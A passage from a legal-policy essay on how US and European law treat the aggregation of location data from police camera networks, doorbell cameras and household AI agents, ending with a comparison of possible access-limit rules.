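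Kagan's opinion can support either side of that argument. Her statement that the Fourth Amendment does not depend on the quantity of information is broad enough to cover the hidden camera. But she relied on *Jones*, where Alito's opinion depended on how long the tracking lasted, and she distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper revealed only movements on public roads. She didn't say that the five justices in *Jones* were wrong to treat long-term GPS tracking, but not short-term tracking, as a search.

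Scholars are still arguing about how far the ruling reaches. According to Solove's description on TeachPrivacy, Kerr argues in a new article, *The Fourth Amendment After Chatrie*, that the Court presented its decision as an application of precedent but repeatedly recast old cases, and that the opinion allows three readings with different consequences. John Wrench, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, believes that the Court has changed the *Katz* test. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court’s New Katz* (2026), he argues that the justices now apply the test in light of founding-era principles, so older rulings do not automatically extend to new situations. On that view, *Knotts* would be a weak basis for approving every new way of watching a public road.

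Kerr still opposes any middle position. Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* summarises a lecture on number-plate cameras in which he argues that a rule based on the number of cameras would encourage police to stay just below the limit. He also thinks a rule against combining data from different cameras would be hard to apply.

The care worker's street shows why that second point matters. If one company stored a year of descriptions from all six doorbells and could search them together, a police request for a single Wednesday would resemble the request in *Chatrie*, because officers would be choosing a piece of a record that already existed. That record would still reveal less than Location History, because the cameras would lose sight of her whenever she went indoors or left the street.

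Now suppose that each household keeps its own log and a detective requests all six, one at a time. Each log covers only one client's front door, so none is an all-encompassing database. The detective creates the comprehensive record himself by combining them. Kagan's argument about choosing from an existing record doesn't fit this case, so the care worker's lawyer would have to rely on the mosaic theory and persuade a judge that six lawful requests together amounted to one search.

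## How have courts judged networks of cameras?

Okello Chatrie's phone logged his position wherever he took it. Fixed cameras produce a patchier record, because each one covers a single spot and a person's location is unknown between them. But the cameras record everyone who passes, including people who left their phones at home.

US judges who have ruled on police camera networks disagree mainly about how to treat gaps in camera coverage. If cameras record a woman entering a neighbourhood and leaving it an hour later, some judges conclude that the police lost track of her for that hour. Others consider what an officer could infer about that hour.

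### A whole city or one house

In 2020, planes photographed Baltimore for its police in a six-month trial. People appeared as blurred dots, and analysts lost track of them indoors and at night. Reconstructing a couple of hours of one person's movements could take hours. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit still ruled, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), that the surveillance was a search and needed a warrant.

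The judges reasoned that people's habits could help police track them from one day to the next, according to Soyfer and Frommer (2026) in *Opening Brief of Appellants*, a brief for two people suing the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its number-plate cameras. Most people start and end the day at home and follow much the same pattern in between, so an officer who lost a dot at night could sometimes find it again the next morning. The officer could then use other police records to put a name to the dot. The court distinguished short-term tracking, which the police could do before the digital age, from prolonged tracking that reveals someone's habits.

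Cameras on utility poles raise the opposite problem, because they record one place for a long time. The table compares two pole-camera cases with Baltimore's planes. The Baltimore figures come from *Eddie Eugene Robinson v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (Beales, 2026).

| Case | What the cameras covered | How long | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore (2021) | About 90% of a city | 12 hours a day, in daylight; police kept the pictures for 45 days | A search |
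| *United States v. Tuggle* (2021) | The outside of one home and its surroundings, from three cameras | About 18 months | Not a search |
| *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022) | The front of one home, from one camera | About 8 months | Three judges for a search, three against |

The judges in *Tuggle* were uneasy about such long surveillance, but reasoned that the cameras recorded only a small part of Travis Tuggle's life and could not follow him when he left. In *Moore-Bush*, all six judges let prosecutors use the footage but split evenly on whether recording it was a search. Chief Judge David Barron, who thought it was, stressed that officers could easily search the recordings, unlike with an ordinary stakeout.

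The length of the surveillance can't explain these results, since 18 months of pole-camera recording was acceptable while Baltimore's aerial tracks, which usually lasted a few hours or less, were not. The planes could connect a person's home with other places, which a pole camera can't do. This difference is limited, though, because 18 months of arrivals and departures at one house would also reveal habits, such as the owner's working hours, regular visitors and nights away.

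### Norfolk's 175 cameras

Number-plate cameras fall between the two because they cover many places, like the planes, but record only what passes each camera. In Norfolk, the police first decided to rent 20 from the company Flock Safety and ended up with 175. Officers chose the sites from maps of violent crime and emergency calls, and added cameras on roads into and out of the city. As a result, some districts have far more cameras than others.

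The cameras photograph about 97% of the cars that pass. Software then reads the plate and records the time, place, colour and model, along with details such as roof racks and bumper stickers. Over four weeks in spring 2025, the system counted 41 million passing vehicles. The police kept each record for 30 days until July 2025, when they cut the period to 21 days to comply with a new state law.

The two people suing are Lee Schmidt, a retired sailor, and Crystal Arrington, a healthcare worker from nearby Portsmouth who often drives clients to appointments. In about four and a half months, Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt's car at least 475 times and Arrington's at least 324 times. With other Flock cameras in the region included, the totals were 526 for Schmidt and 849 for Arrington.

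In *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, decided on 27 January 2026, Judge Mark Davis allowed the two plaintiffs to sue over the collection of their data, although no officer had looked up their plates, but he ruled for the city. In his view, surveillance becomes a search only when it catalogues "the whole, or nearly the whole, of a person's movements", and Norfolk's cameras recorded people too rarely and in too few places to do that.

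He drew on calculations by the city's expert, the labour economist Valentin Estevez. Over 21-day periods, the cameras recorded Schmidt an average of 3.2 times a day and Arrington 2.1 times. The average gap between sightings was 47.5 minutes and 3.5 miles for Schmidt, and 49.5 minutes and 2.5 miles for Arrington. The phone records in *Carpenter* had averaged 101 locations a day.

### What an officer could infer from the gaps

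Soyfer and Frommer argue on appeal that Davis applied the wrong test. They say that under the Baltimore ruling, a court should ask whether the technology can reveal habits, whether it is much cheaper than human surveillance, and whether it lets police look into the past. None of these questions requires a nearly complete record.

They also object to the averages. Suppose cameras record a commuter's car twice on the way to work, 15 minutes apart, and twice on the way home eight and a half hours later, again 15 minutes apart. The three gaps average three hours, which makes the record look nearly empty, even though the car was parked during the long gap and the gap within each journey was only 15 minutes.

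A gap between sightings can even be the most revealing part of the record. Cameras recorded Arrington's car 14 times in one day, including once on the way into her father's neighbourhood and once on the way out about an hour later. Andrew Wheeler, a crime analyst who testified for her, inferred that she had visited her father and estimated how long she stayed. Similarly, the care worker's 75-minute gap on Wednesdays suggested a clinic visit.

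Estevez called such inferences speculative, and Wheeler accepted that they were not certain. Someone also has to know that Arrington's father lives there. Davis therefore treated the cameras as one source of evidence that officers would have to combine with others. But Baltimore's police also had to do this, and the Fourth Circuit still found that they had conducted a search, which is a difficulty for Norfolk.

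The residents' other expert, the mathematician Chad Higdon-Topaz, simulated more than 15,000 car journeys within Norfolk, based on real travel patterns, to estimate what the cameras could record. About 79% of the journeys passed at least one camera, and in 55% an officer could have inferred at least part of the route. For a driver with six regular journeys, he estimated a 99.4% chance that an officer could reconstruct at least one, a 94.4% chance for at least two and a 77.9% chance for at least three.

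The second set of figures probably overstates how evenly the risk is spread. Higdon-Topaz seems to have treated the six journeys as roughly independent, because assuming independence and a 55% chance for each gives nearly the same figures (99.2%, 93.1% and 74.5%). But most of a person's journeys start or end at the same home, so all six may be reconstructed for someone in a district full of cameras and none for someone in a district without them. Soyfer and Frommer also exaggerate when they write that the cameras can capture "virtually every car trip", since one simulated journey in five passed no cameras.

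The lawyers' comparison of hourly rates is even weaker, because it spreads the phone records over 24 hours, including the hours when Carpenter was asleep, but counts the cars only when they were moving. Carpenter's 101 daily records come to about four an hour. Norfolk's cameras recorded each resident three or more times on roughly three-quarters of the days when they recorded that resident at all. Since people drive for about an hour a day, the lawyers conclude that the rates are similar.

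The residents have the better argument on the legal test in the Fourth Circuit, because that court ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes even though they came nowhere near recording all of anyone's movements. Norfolk has a stronger case on the facts, because its number-plate cameras cannot follow a person continuously for part of a day, as the planes could. No decision on the appeal had surfaced by the end of November 2026.

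### One photograph or a month of them

Eddie Robinson challenged a single search of the network, rather than the entire network as that lawsuit did. In November 2023, somebody broke into a Norfolk shop and stole lottery tickets. Hours later, a man tried to cash one at a petrol station, where a security camera recorded his white BMW with black rims but not its plate. A detective searched two hours of Flock records by make and model and found a picture that showed the plate. He then got Robinson's name and photograph from the state's vehicle database.

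Virginia's Court of Appeals ruled in April 2026 that the detective had not needed a warrant. Writing for the court, Beales relied on two earlier decisions. In *Knotts*, the Supreme Court had allowed police to use a beeper to follow a car. In *Commonwealth v. Church* (October 2025), the Court of Appeals had said that drivers can't expect their plates to go unseen. Beales also stressed that Flock's pictures show vehicles, not people, and that the cameras had not recorded all of Robinson's travels.

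Beales contrasted Norfolk's cameras with the 127 days of phone records in *Carpenter*. That overstates the gap between the cases, because the Supreme Court had found that accessing seven days of records was enough to count as a search. But he carefully limited the ruling to the cameras Norfolk has now and declined to speculate about when, or whether, a larger system would produce a comprehensive record.

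The police want a larger system. One internal message said they were "in desperate need of more cameras", and they plan to install 65 video cameras in roughly the same areas as the plate readers. Under Davis's test, the new cameras would matter only if the network came close to recording all of a person's movements. Soyfer and Frommer think the network crossed the line long ago. Neither Davis's test nor Beales's caution specifies how many cameras would be too many.

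Both rulings came before *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court refused to make the protection of phone-location records depend on how much the police obtained. That refusal weakens any argument that relies on counting sightings. The other half of the judges' reasoning is largely unaffected, because phone records can place someone inside a home or a hospital, while Norfolk's cameras photograph cars on public roads.

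Trial judges have since disagreed about which half matters more. On 1 October 2026, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out Flock evidence against Melisa Kyle in a drug-trafficking case. Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and became one of the first federal judges to find that searching stored plate records can violate the Fourth Amendment, according to Smalley (2026) in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*. A deputy had looked up the car for no apparent reason except its California plate and received a month of records, with more than 50 sightings across several states.

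In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Lewis described the database as giving "a snapshot of the suspect's location" on a public road. Like Beales, he refused to speculate about what Flock's cameras might be able to do in future. A Flock spokesman said that most courts, including others in Oklahoma, had sided with the police, and predicted that a higher court would overturn Hill's ruling.

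"Snapshot" is a fair description of the picture of Robinson's BMW but not of Kyle's 50 sightings, which could show where she regularly went. A judge might therefore want to let officers look for an unknown car at a crime scene without a warrant but require one for a known car's history. *Chatrie* makes that compromise harder to justify, because the police there also began with a place and a time and asked who had been present. To allow the search in Robinson's case, a judge would have to rely on the kind of record involved, and the same argument would allow the deputy's search for Kyle.

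In the lecture published by Stanford Law School, Orin Kerr says he expects judges to move towards one of two extremes for this reason. They would rule either that every use of Flock cameras is a search or that no use of them on public roads is. The federal Fifth Circuit appeals court heard arguments about the cameras this autumn, so it may choose between these positions before the Supreme Court does.

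### How private doorbells would compare

These rulings all concern the police, but the features the judges weighed also determine how much a private network could reveal. Applying their reasoning to doorbells is an analogy that none of these courts made.

The biggest change would be in the density of cameras. Norfolk has roughly 90,000 households. If one in ten had a doorbell camera that agents could search as part of a shared network, the network would contain about 9,000 cameras, around 50 times as many as the police rent. Those cameras would also be in more revealing places. Wheeler had to infer from sightings near her father's neighbourhood that Arrington had visited him, whereas a doorbell camera at his house would record her at the door. The network would still have gaps on main roads, around offices and on streets where few people own a camera.

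A doorbell can also serve as a pole camera, since it points at the same stretch of street for years and may cover the front door opposite. The judges in *Tuggle* were reassured that the cameras could not follow the suspect once he left home, but a network of searchable doorbells along his route could. It would combine the long duration of the pole cameras with some of the breadth of Baltimore's planes, even though each household had installed only one camera.

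Limiting how long a camera company stores footage would help less than it appears to. Norfolk's police delete plate records after 21 days but believe the limit does not cover data an officer has downloaded. A household's agent could likewise keep its own text log after the camera company had deleted the video. Different households' logs would also expire at different times, as records already do in the linked police plate databases that ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes. If five households on the care worker's street deleted their logs after a month but the sixth had already copied them, the limit would protect her very little.

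Doorbells would make identification more direct but less reliable. Flock Safety stresses in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* that its plate readers perform no facial recognition and "cannot be queried to find people". Even so, the detective in Robinson's case needed only one more database to get a name and a face. A doorbell records the face, so Beales's point that the pictures show only vehicles would not apply. But without a number plate to read, software could confuse the care worker with her colleague.

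Searching the past depends on what the network stores. If agents could open only live video, a neighbour who became curious about the care worker on Friday could not find out where she had been on Wednesday. With stored descriptions, he could do what the deputy did with Kyle's plate and get a month of sightings at once. It would also cost him almost nothing, because the households have already paid for their doorbells. Soyfer and Frommer estimate that posting officers at all of Norfolk's camera sites day and night would cost more than $32 million a year, compared with $437,500 for the cameras.

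Logging who searched for what might not deter him. Norfolk's system logged every search, but no police official looked at the logs until May 2025. By then, officers had made more than 230,000 searches. One officer had repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason for a search. Another had given "protestor identification", and nobody had asked why.

Each sighting would reveal more if it were linked to other data. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation supporting the Norfolk residents, argues that police can combine plate records with other data to infer people's identities. Flock sells a tool that finds cars that repeatedly appear at the same places at around the same times, which can suggest that the drivers know each other. A personal agent might instead have its user's messages, contacts and calendar, any of which could contain the care worker's name.

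Private and police networks are already partly connected. Norfolk's police department can use 43 plate readers in the city besides its own, including some at Home Depot and Lowe's shops, and the department shares its data with hundreds of other agencies. Sanders describes how such sharing let police in Texas search 83,000 cameras across the country in May 2025 for a woman they believed had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that officers wanted to get her to a hospital.

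A doorbell network would be much harder to measure than Norfolk's. Davis and Beales could find out how many cameras they were judging because one police department had rented them under a contract. Ten neighbours could connect their doorbells to a private app on Monday and disconnect half of them on Friday, and their agents could still keep the descriptions from all ten.

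## What law limits a private person's agent?

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and people acting for it. If police officers compiled a record of the care worker's week from six doorbell cameras, her lawyer could argue that they needed a warrant. But a neighbour's agent could track her for a year without violating the amendment, as long as the neighbour wasn't acting for the state.

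A person can help the police without legally acting for the state. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), officers asked a murder suspect's wife about his guns, and she fetched them for the officers. The Supreme Court ruled that she had acted of her own accord. A household would find it harder to claim that it had acted of its own accord if its agent watched for the care worker every morning on a detective's instructions.

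### How private records reach the police

Police can often get a household's recordings just by asking. The household may share them, and the care worker can't stop it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a courier company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called the authorities. The Supreme Court held that officers may examine what a private party has already found and shown them. So if number 31's agent had already combined the six logs, the household could hand over the combined record. The detective would then never make the six separate requests that the care worker's lawyer would want a judge to consider together.

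Officers can also buy records. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes how US Customs and Border Protection bought phone-location data from the broker Venntel. Spreadsheets that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained held hundreds of thousands of location points, a small fraction of what the agency could get. *Chatrie* left unsettled whether such a purchase is a search, and Congress has not passed a bill that would require a warrant.

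Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compares the practice to paying a landlord $100 for a spare key instead of asking a judge for a warrant. The comparison works less well for doorbell cameras because a household lawfully holds the footage of its own front step, whereas a landlord has no right to sell entry to a tenant's home.

If nobody will give or sell the records, officers can demand them with a warrant or, for some records, a subpoena. The digital-rights group EFF reports that Amazon complies with some police demands, but that the company says it has no technical way to list every camera that has identified a particular person. A company that ran the agents for a whole street might well have that ability, since its users would want to run similar searches.

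### Watching somebody too much in public

In the United States, the care worker's most obvious claim against a neighbour is for intrusion upon seclusion. In most states she would have to show that the neighbour intentionally intruded on her private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Observing someone in public usually doesn't qualify, but the court in Nader v. General Motors (1970) left room for exceptions.

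Ralph Nader, a critic of General Motors' cars, alleged that the company had set out to intimidate him before he published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. According to his complaint, its agents questioned his acquaintances, tapped his phone and followed him in public, once getting close enough in a bank to see the denominations of the notes he was withdrawing. New York's highest court had to predict how courts in Washington, D.C., would treat these claims. In *Nader v. General Motors Corp.* (1970), Chief Judge Fuld wrote that merely observing someone in public does not invade their privacy, but that surveillance can be so "overzealous" that the victim can sue. He added that the fact that Nader was in a bank did not entitle anyone to find out how much money he was taking out.

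Fuld's reasoning about the acquaintances works against the care worker. He found no invasion of privacy in questioning them, because Nader had presumably told them these things and took the risk that they would repeat them. The pooled log looks much like six such interviews, since each household contributes only what it learned when she came to its door. She could reply that none of the households knew about the clinic, but Fuld also required that the information be unavailable through "normal inquiry or observation", and anybody standing outside the clinic could have seen her go in.

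Judge Charles Breitel agreed with the result but wanted the law to consider the acts together. He wrote that somebody might invade privacy through "extensive or exhaustive monitoring and cataloguing of acts normally disconnected and anonymous", and thought that allegations that failed separately might succeed together. This is essentially the mosaic theory, applied to a private company forty years before *Maynard*. But Breitel said only that the point was arguable, and he was not writing for the court. General Motors settled later that year, so no jury decided whether its surveillance had gone too far.

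Even on Breitel's view, the tort would mainly apply to a neighbour who kept asking where the care worker had been. It would be less likely to reach the five households whose agents answered him, because each supplied only one log and none compiled a record of anyone's life. A judge might also hesitate to call a single typed question highly offensive, although it could produce a more complete record than General Motors' detectives did.

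Stalking laws are more explicit about repeated acts. The federal statute requires a "course of conduct" of at least two acts and an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate the victim, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. Someone who tracked the care worker out of curiosity would lack that intent.

### Recording what people say

The law protects sound more strongly than pictures. US federal law forbids intentionally intercepting a spoken conversation that the speakers can reasonably expect to be private. It allows interception if one participant consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort. Some states, including Washington, require every participant's consent.

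At number 9, the client could therefore consent to the doorbell recording her conversation with the care worker, and that would normally satisfy federal law. In Washington, the care worker would also have to consent if a court considered a doorstep conversation private. If the care worker and a colleague talked there without the client, the client's consent would not count under either law, because the client was not part of the conversation.

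In a dispute over Amazon's Alexa speakers, a judge applied these rules to a device that somebody else had installed. The speakers sometimes mistake another sound for their wake word and record a conversation by accident. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), this accounts for about one in 100 recordings. Judge Robert Lasnik let three people who had not registered a speaker pursue claims over the accidental recordings.

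Amazon argued that whoever registered the speaker accepted its terms for the whole household. Lasnik agreed in the case of Michael McNealy, who had bought the device with his wife and let her set it up for both of them, but not in the case of Lorlie Tesoriero, because nothing showed that she had been involved when her husband bought and registered their speaker. A visiting care worker has even less connection to the owner's contract than a spouse does.

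But Lasnik limited Tesoriero's claim under Washington law, though not her federal claim, to recordings made before the lawsuit began. By then she clearly knew about the accidental recordings, and he held that she had consented to later ones by continuing to live with the speaker. On that reasoning, a sign beside the doorbell could defeat the care worker's claim under Washington law, even though her job requires her to stand there.

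Recording law doesn't take accumulation into account. Lasnik wrote that deciding whether the accidental recordings contained private conversations "requires a recording-by-recording analysis", so a hundred trivial remarks would not become a private conversation just because someone had collected them. However, the federal statute still applies after a recording leaves the device, because it forbids people to disclose or use a conversation they know was unlawfully intercepted. If number 9's agent sent the neighbours a transcript of such a conversation, a neighbour who knew how it was obtained could be liable for using it. These laws would not cover a silent clip or a note that she arrived at 8:05.

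### Faceprints and the Familiar Faces lawsuit

Ring's Familiar Faces feature can notify a camera's owner of "Chris at Front Door" instead of an unnamed person. Ring launched it in the United States in December 2025, and owners have to switch it on. To recognize Chris, the software scans everyone who comes into view and converts each face into a set of numbers called a faceprint. Ring says it deletes an unnamed profile after 30 days without a match and any profile after 180 days without one, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*.

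Illinois has the strictest relevant law. It requires a private entity to get a person's written consent before collecting their faceprint, and it lets individuals sue over violations. Miller Shah's *Alarm Bells Ring* reports that in 2022 a federal judge let a class action against Ring go ahead under that law. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the plaintiffs did not own Ring doorbells. The statute's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so a Chicago resident who built a private app to make faceprints of passers-by could be liable too.

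Elsewhere, bystanders often depend on officials to act for them. Texas obtained a $1.375 billion settlement from Google, partly over claims that Nest cameras had captured the faces of people who didn't use Google's products. EFF says that Colorado requires companies to get consent and that Maryland essentially forbids them to collect bystanders' biometric data, but only regulators can enforce those rules. A 2023 Washington law lets individuals sue. Familiar Faces is unavailable in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon.

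On 1 June 2026, Virginia resident Charles Sigwalt sued Amazon and Ring over the feature. Hecht Partners' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ring scanned his face when he visited friends and relatives. Sigwalt seeks to represent everyone in the United States whose face the feature has processed. Virginia has no equivalent of the Illinois law, so his lawyers relied on broader laws, including those on consumer protection, computer crime and intrusion upon seclusion. The case continues as *Ortega v. Amazon*, with an amended complaint, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Hagens Berman. Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection* reports a similar suit by Virginia residents against Google.

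In September, Amazon asked the judge to dismiss the case. Two of its arguments are that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they can't use general laws to create biometric claims that legislators never authorised (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

Amazon's second argument looks strong against the part of Sigwalt's complaint that relies on Virginia's data-protection statute. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that statute, and its definition of biometric data excludes data generated from a photograph or video. It also doesn't protect people acting in a commercial or employment context, so it probably wouldn't cover the care worker on her rounds. Amazon's first argument points to a wider problem, because visitors have to prove what a doorbell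 system did to them even though they know the least about it and can't see whether it is scanning faces.

Biometric laws apply from the first faceprint, even if no record of someone's life has built up. In a 2023 case about White Castle's fingerprint scans of its staff, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan was a separate violation. Legislators changed the law the next year so that a person can recover damages only once for repeated scans by the same method. Even the earlier rule only multiplied damages by the number of scans, regardless of what the scans revealed together.

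On the care worker's street, these laws could apply to a household that labelled her face or to the company that scanned it, depending on the state. They would not stop agents from matching her by her tunic and timetable. The Illinois law excludes physical descriptions such as height and hair colour, and a sentence about a woman in navy contains no faceprint.

### When the government sues the company

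The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring of giving every employee and contractor access to customers' private videos and using them to train algorithms without consent. One employee had watched thousands of recordings of women, some from cameras in bathrooms and bedrooms. Weak security had also let hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers.

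Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, and Claims Journal (2024) reported that customers were due more than $5.6 million of it in refunds. Bystanders got no money, but Ring also had to delete old videos and face data, and any models and algorithms it had derived from them. If the same remedy were applied to pooled logs, it would cover the clips, an agent's descriptions of the care worker, and its guess about the clinic.

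The FTC came closer to addressing accumulation in December 2024, when it accused Venntel's parent company, Gravy Analytics, of unfairly selling sensitive facts inferred from people's movements, such as their medical decisions and religious views. Gravy settled, so no court tested the theory. If the theory is sound, a company that sold the care worker's inferred clinic visits could be breaking the law even if it had obtained every sighting lawfully. The FTC could also pursue an agent company that promised to keep households' logs separate and then combined them. But the FTC would have no obvious case against six neighbours who pooled their logs as a hobby, because its powers concern commerce.

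### Europe's household exemption

European data-protection law, by contrast, covers almost anyone who handles information about an identifiable person on a computer, but exempts individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity". Without that exemption, you would have legal duties just for keeping friends' birthdays on your phone.

František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, tried to use the exemption for a security camera he had installed after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The footage helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom complained about the recording. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption did not apply, because the camera covered a public space. Mondaq's *All Quiet on the Home Front* explains that the judges gave weight to the word "purely" and read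 the exemption narrowly to protect people's private lives. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš* applies the same reading to the current law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Losing the exemption meant that Ryneš had to follow data protection rules, not that his camera was illegal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014) notes that the law can still take account of an owner's legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. The households on the care worker's street would have to follow data protection rules too if their doorbells filmed the pavement. She could then ask each household for a copy of its data about her and object to how it was using that data.

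The GDPR doesn't set a number of sightings above which a record becomes unlawful, but several of its rules get harder to satisfy as the record grows. People may collect only the data their purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary, and they generally can't reuse it for an incompatible purpose. A household that films its doorstep to deter burglars would struggle to show that deterring them required telling the neighbours when its carer left.

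Inferences can also trigger stricter rules. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU court held that a spouse's name could count as sensitive data because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The care worker's 75-minute gap might likewise become health data once an agent concluded that she was visiting a clinic. Handling health data generally requires explicit consent or another specific exception, and there is no exception for a neighbour's curiosity. The EU approach comes closer than any of the US rules to treating a deduction as more sensitive than the facts behind it.

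Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and in *Fairhurst v. Woodard* (2021) a county court judge applied them to Ring devices. Mary Fairhurst, who had left her home in distress over a neighbour's cameras, sued him for harassment, nuisance and breach of data-protection law. The judge found that the doorbell's video of her walking past was mostly incidental, and that the neighbour's interest in protecting his home outweighed her objection to it. But the judge also found that the microphones picked up conversations from much further away than crime prevention could justify, and that filming by another camera, aimed along the driveway, was excessive.

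She rejected the nuisance claim but upheld the harassment claim, partly because the neighbour had misled Fairhurst about what his cameras recorded. Harassment in English law requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two incidents, so it takes repetition into account. It would cover a neighbour who tormented the care worker with what he knew, but probably not one who quietly read her timetable. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Its treatment of the doorbell suggests that each of the six households could justify its own video, so the care worker would do better to challenge the exchange of logs.

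### Who is responsible for the combined record?

Suppose a man at number 31 asks his agent where the care worker goes on Wednesdays. His agent queries number 22's agent, gets her departure time and suggests that she goes to the clinic. The GDPR places most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. People who decide this together can be joint controllers.

In 2018 the EU court ruled that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who took notes about people they visited while preaching door to door could not use the household exemption. Their religious community shared responsibility for the notes because it had organised and encouraged the preaching, whether or not it ever saw the notes. By analogy, six households that agreed to pool their logs could be joint controllers of the combined logs, including a household that never searched them. Under the GDPR, the care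 worker could then claim all of her compensation from any household that bore some responsibility for the damage, and the households would have to divide the cost among themselves.

Without such an agreement, responsibility probably divides where the data changes hands. In a 2019 case about Facebook's "Like" button, the same court held that a shopping website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later. The household at number 22 would be responsible for releasing the departure time, and the man at number 31 for using it to work out where she had been.

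The agent's provider is harder to classify. A company that only follows its customers' instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. It becomes a controller if it uses the data for its own purposes, for example by building a shared memory to improve its product. But the man at number 31 never told his agent to contact number 22. *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025) explains that neither the user nor the designer of an agent specifies how it will complete a task. If the user chose only the question and the company designed an agent that consults the neighbours, there is a good argument that the user and the company share responsibility.

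The camera platform is responsible for what it does itself, such as making faceprints. Ring's terms make developers responsible for the footage they receive, but a European court would look at who actually made the decisions. The court could still hold the platform partly responsible if the platform designed the exchange between households.

US law has no general counterpart to joint control over a neighbour's data. Colorado applies a similar idea to companies that jointly decide how to process biometric data. In a tort case, however, the care worker would usually have to prove what each defendant did and intended, and the owner of number 22 could truthfully say he did not know his agent was answering questions about her.

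Regulators have begun to address agents, but mostly as tools that organisations use. In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, which states that organisations remain responsible for the data-protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy. Under this position a company can't blame its software, but how to divide responsibility among six households and their suppliers remains unclear.

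Berrick points out that an agent's action logs may themselves be personal data. If the log at number 31 showed a search for the care worker every Wednesday, she could ask to see it under the GDPR, but she would first have to suspect that the household had an agent.

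## What should an access limit count?

Most of the care worker's legal claims arise only after somebody has pieced her week together. An access limit would apply earlier, when an agent requests the data. The legislature, camera company or agent maker that writes the limit has to decide what it should count.

The simplest option is a single-request rule, which applies to each request without counting earlier ones. A cumulative limit also counts what the person asking has already learned about someone. An archive rule restricts any search of a combined archive, even if the answer is a single word. A setting rule allows a request only if its purpose fits the setting the data came from, so a household could use information from a care visit to organise care but not to satisfy its curiosity.

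Suppose the six households on the care worker's street have pooled their doorbell logs, and the man at number 31 asks his agent three questions. He asks whether his parking space, which a neighbour's camera covers, is free, and who came to his door today. Then he shows the agent a picture of the care worker and asks where she has been this week. The table adds two harder cases. In one, he asks for each household's log one day at a time. In the other, a parent on the street is looking for a missing child.

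| Request | Single-request rule | Cumulative limit | Archive rule | Setting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is my parking space free?" | Allows | Allows | Allows, using a live picture | Allows |
| "Who came to my door today?" | Allows | Allows, but may add to each visitor's total | Allows, using his own log | Allows |
| "Where has this woman been this week?" | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks without special permission | Blocks, unless an accepted purpose needs the whole week |
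| The same week in 30 small requests | Allows | Allows the first few | Blocks without special permission | Blocks if the agent knows the real purpose |
| "Where is my missing child?" | Blocks without an exception | Blocks once the total is reached | Blocks without an exception | Allows |

### Judging each request alone

A single-request rule can be strict. A good version would refuse any request for one person's movements across several cameras, including the direct question about the woman's week. The rule is also predictable, and an agent can follow it without keeping a file on her.

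Many agents already work roughly this way. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that four at least sometimes asked the user to approve actions as they came up. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that fell under a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance. They warn that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much. The care worker's street has a more basic problem, because the person approving each request is the man who wants to know where she has been.

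He can get around the rule by asking for one household's log for one day at a time. Covering six households over five working days takes 30 requests, and the answers cover all 40 of her visits. The rule allows every request because each involves only one camera, and an agent could send all 30 within seconds.

A stricter rule would also block requests made for good reason. On a Wednesday, he can work out the gap in her morning just by asking when she left number 22, because his own doorbell recorded her arrival. A rule that blocked this request would also stop him from checking whether she had left number 22 on a day when she was an hour late and not answering her phone.

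### Keeping a running total

A cumulative limit directly targets aggregation harm. Soon after the Supreme Court's GPS-tracking case, the law professor Christopher Slobogin proposed a statute that would set such a limit for the police and put the mosaic theory into practice (*Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society*, 2012). According to Gray and Citron (2013), in *The Right to Quantitative Privacy*, its restrictions would cover even officers who watch somebody in person for longer than twenty minutes. Officers can check that threshold with a watch.

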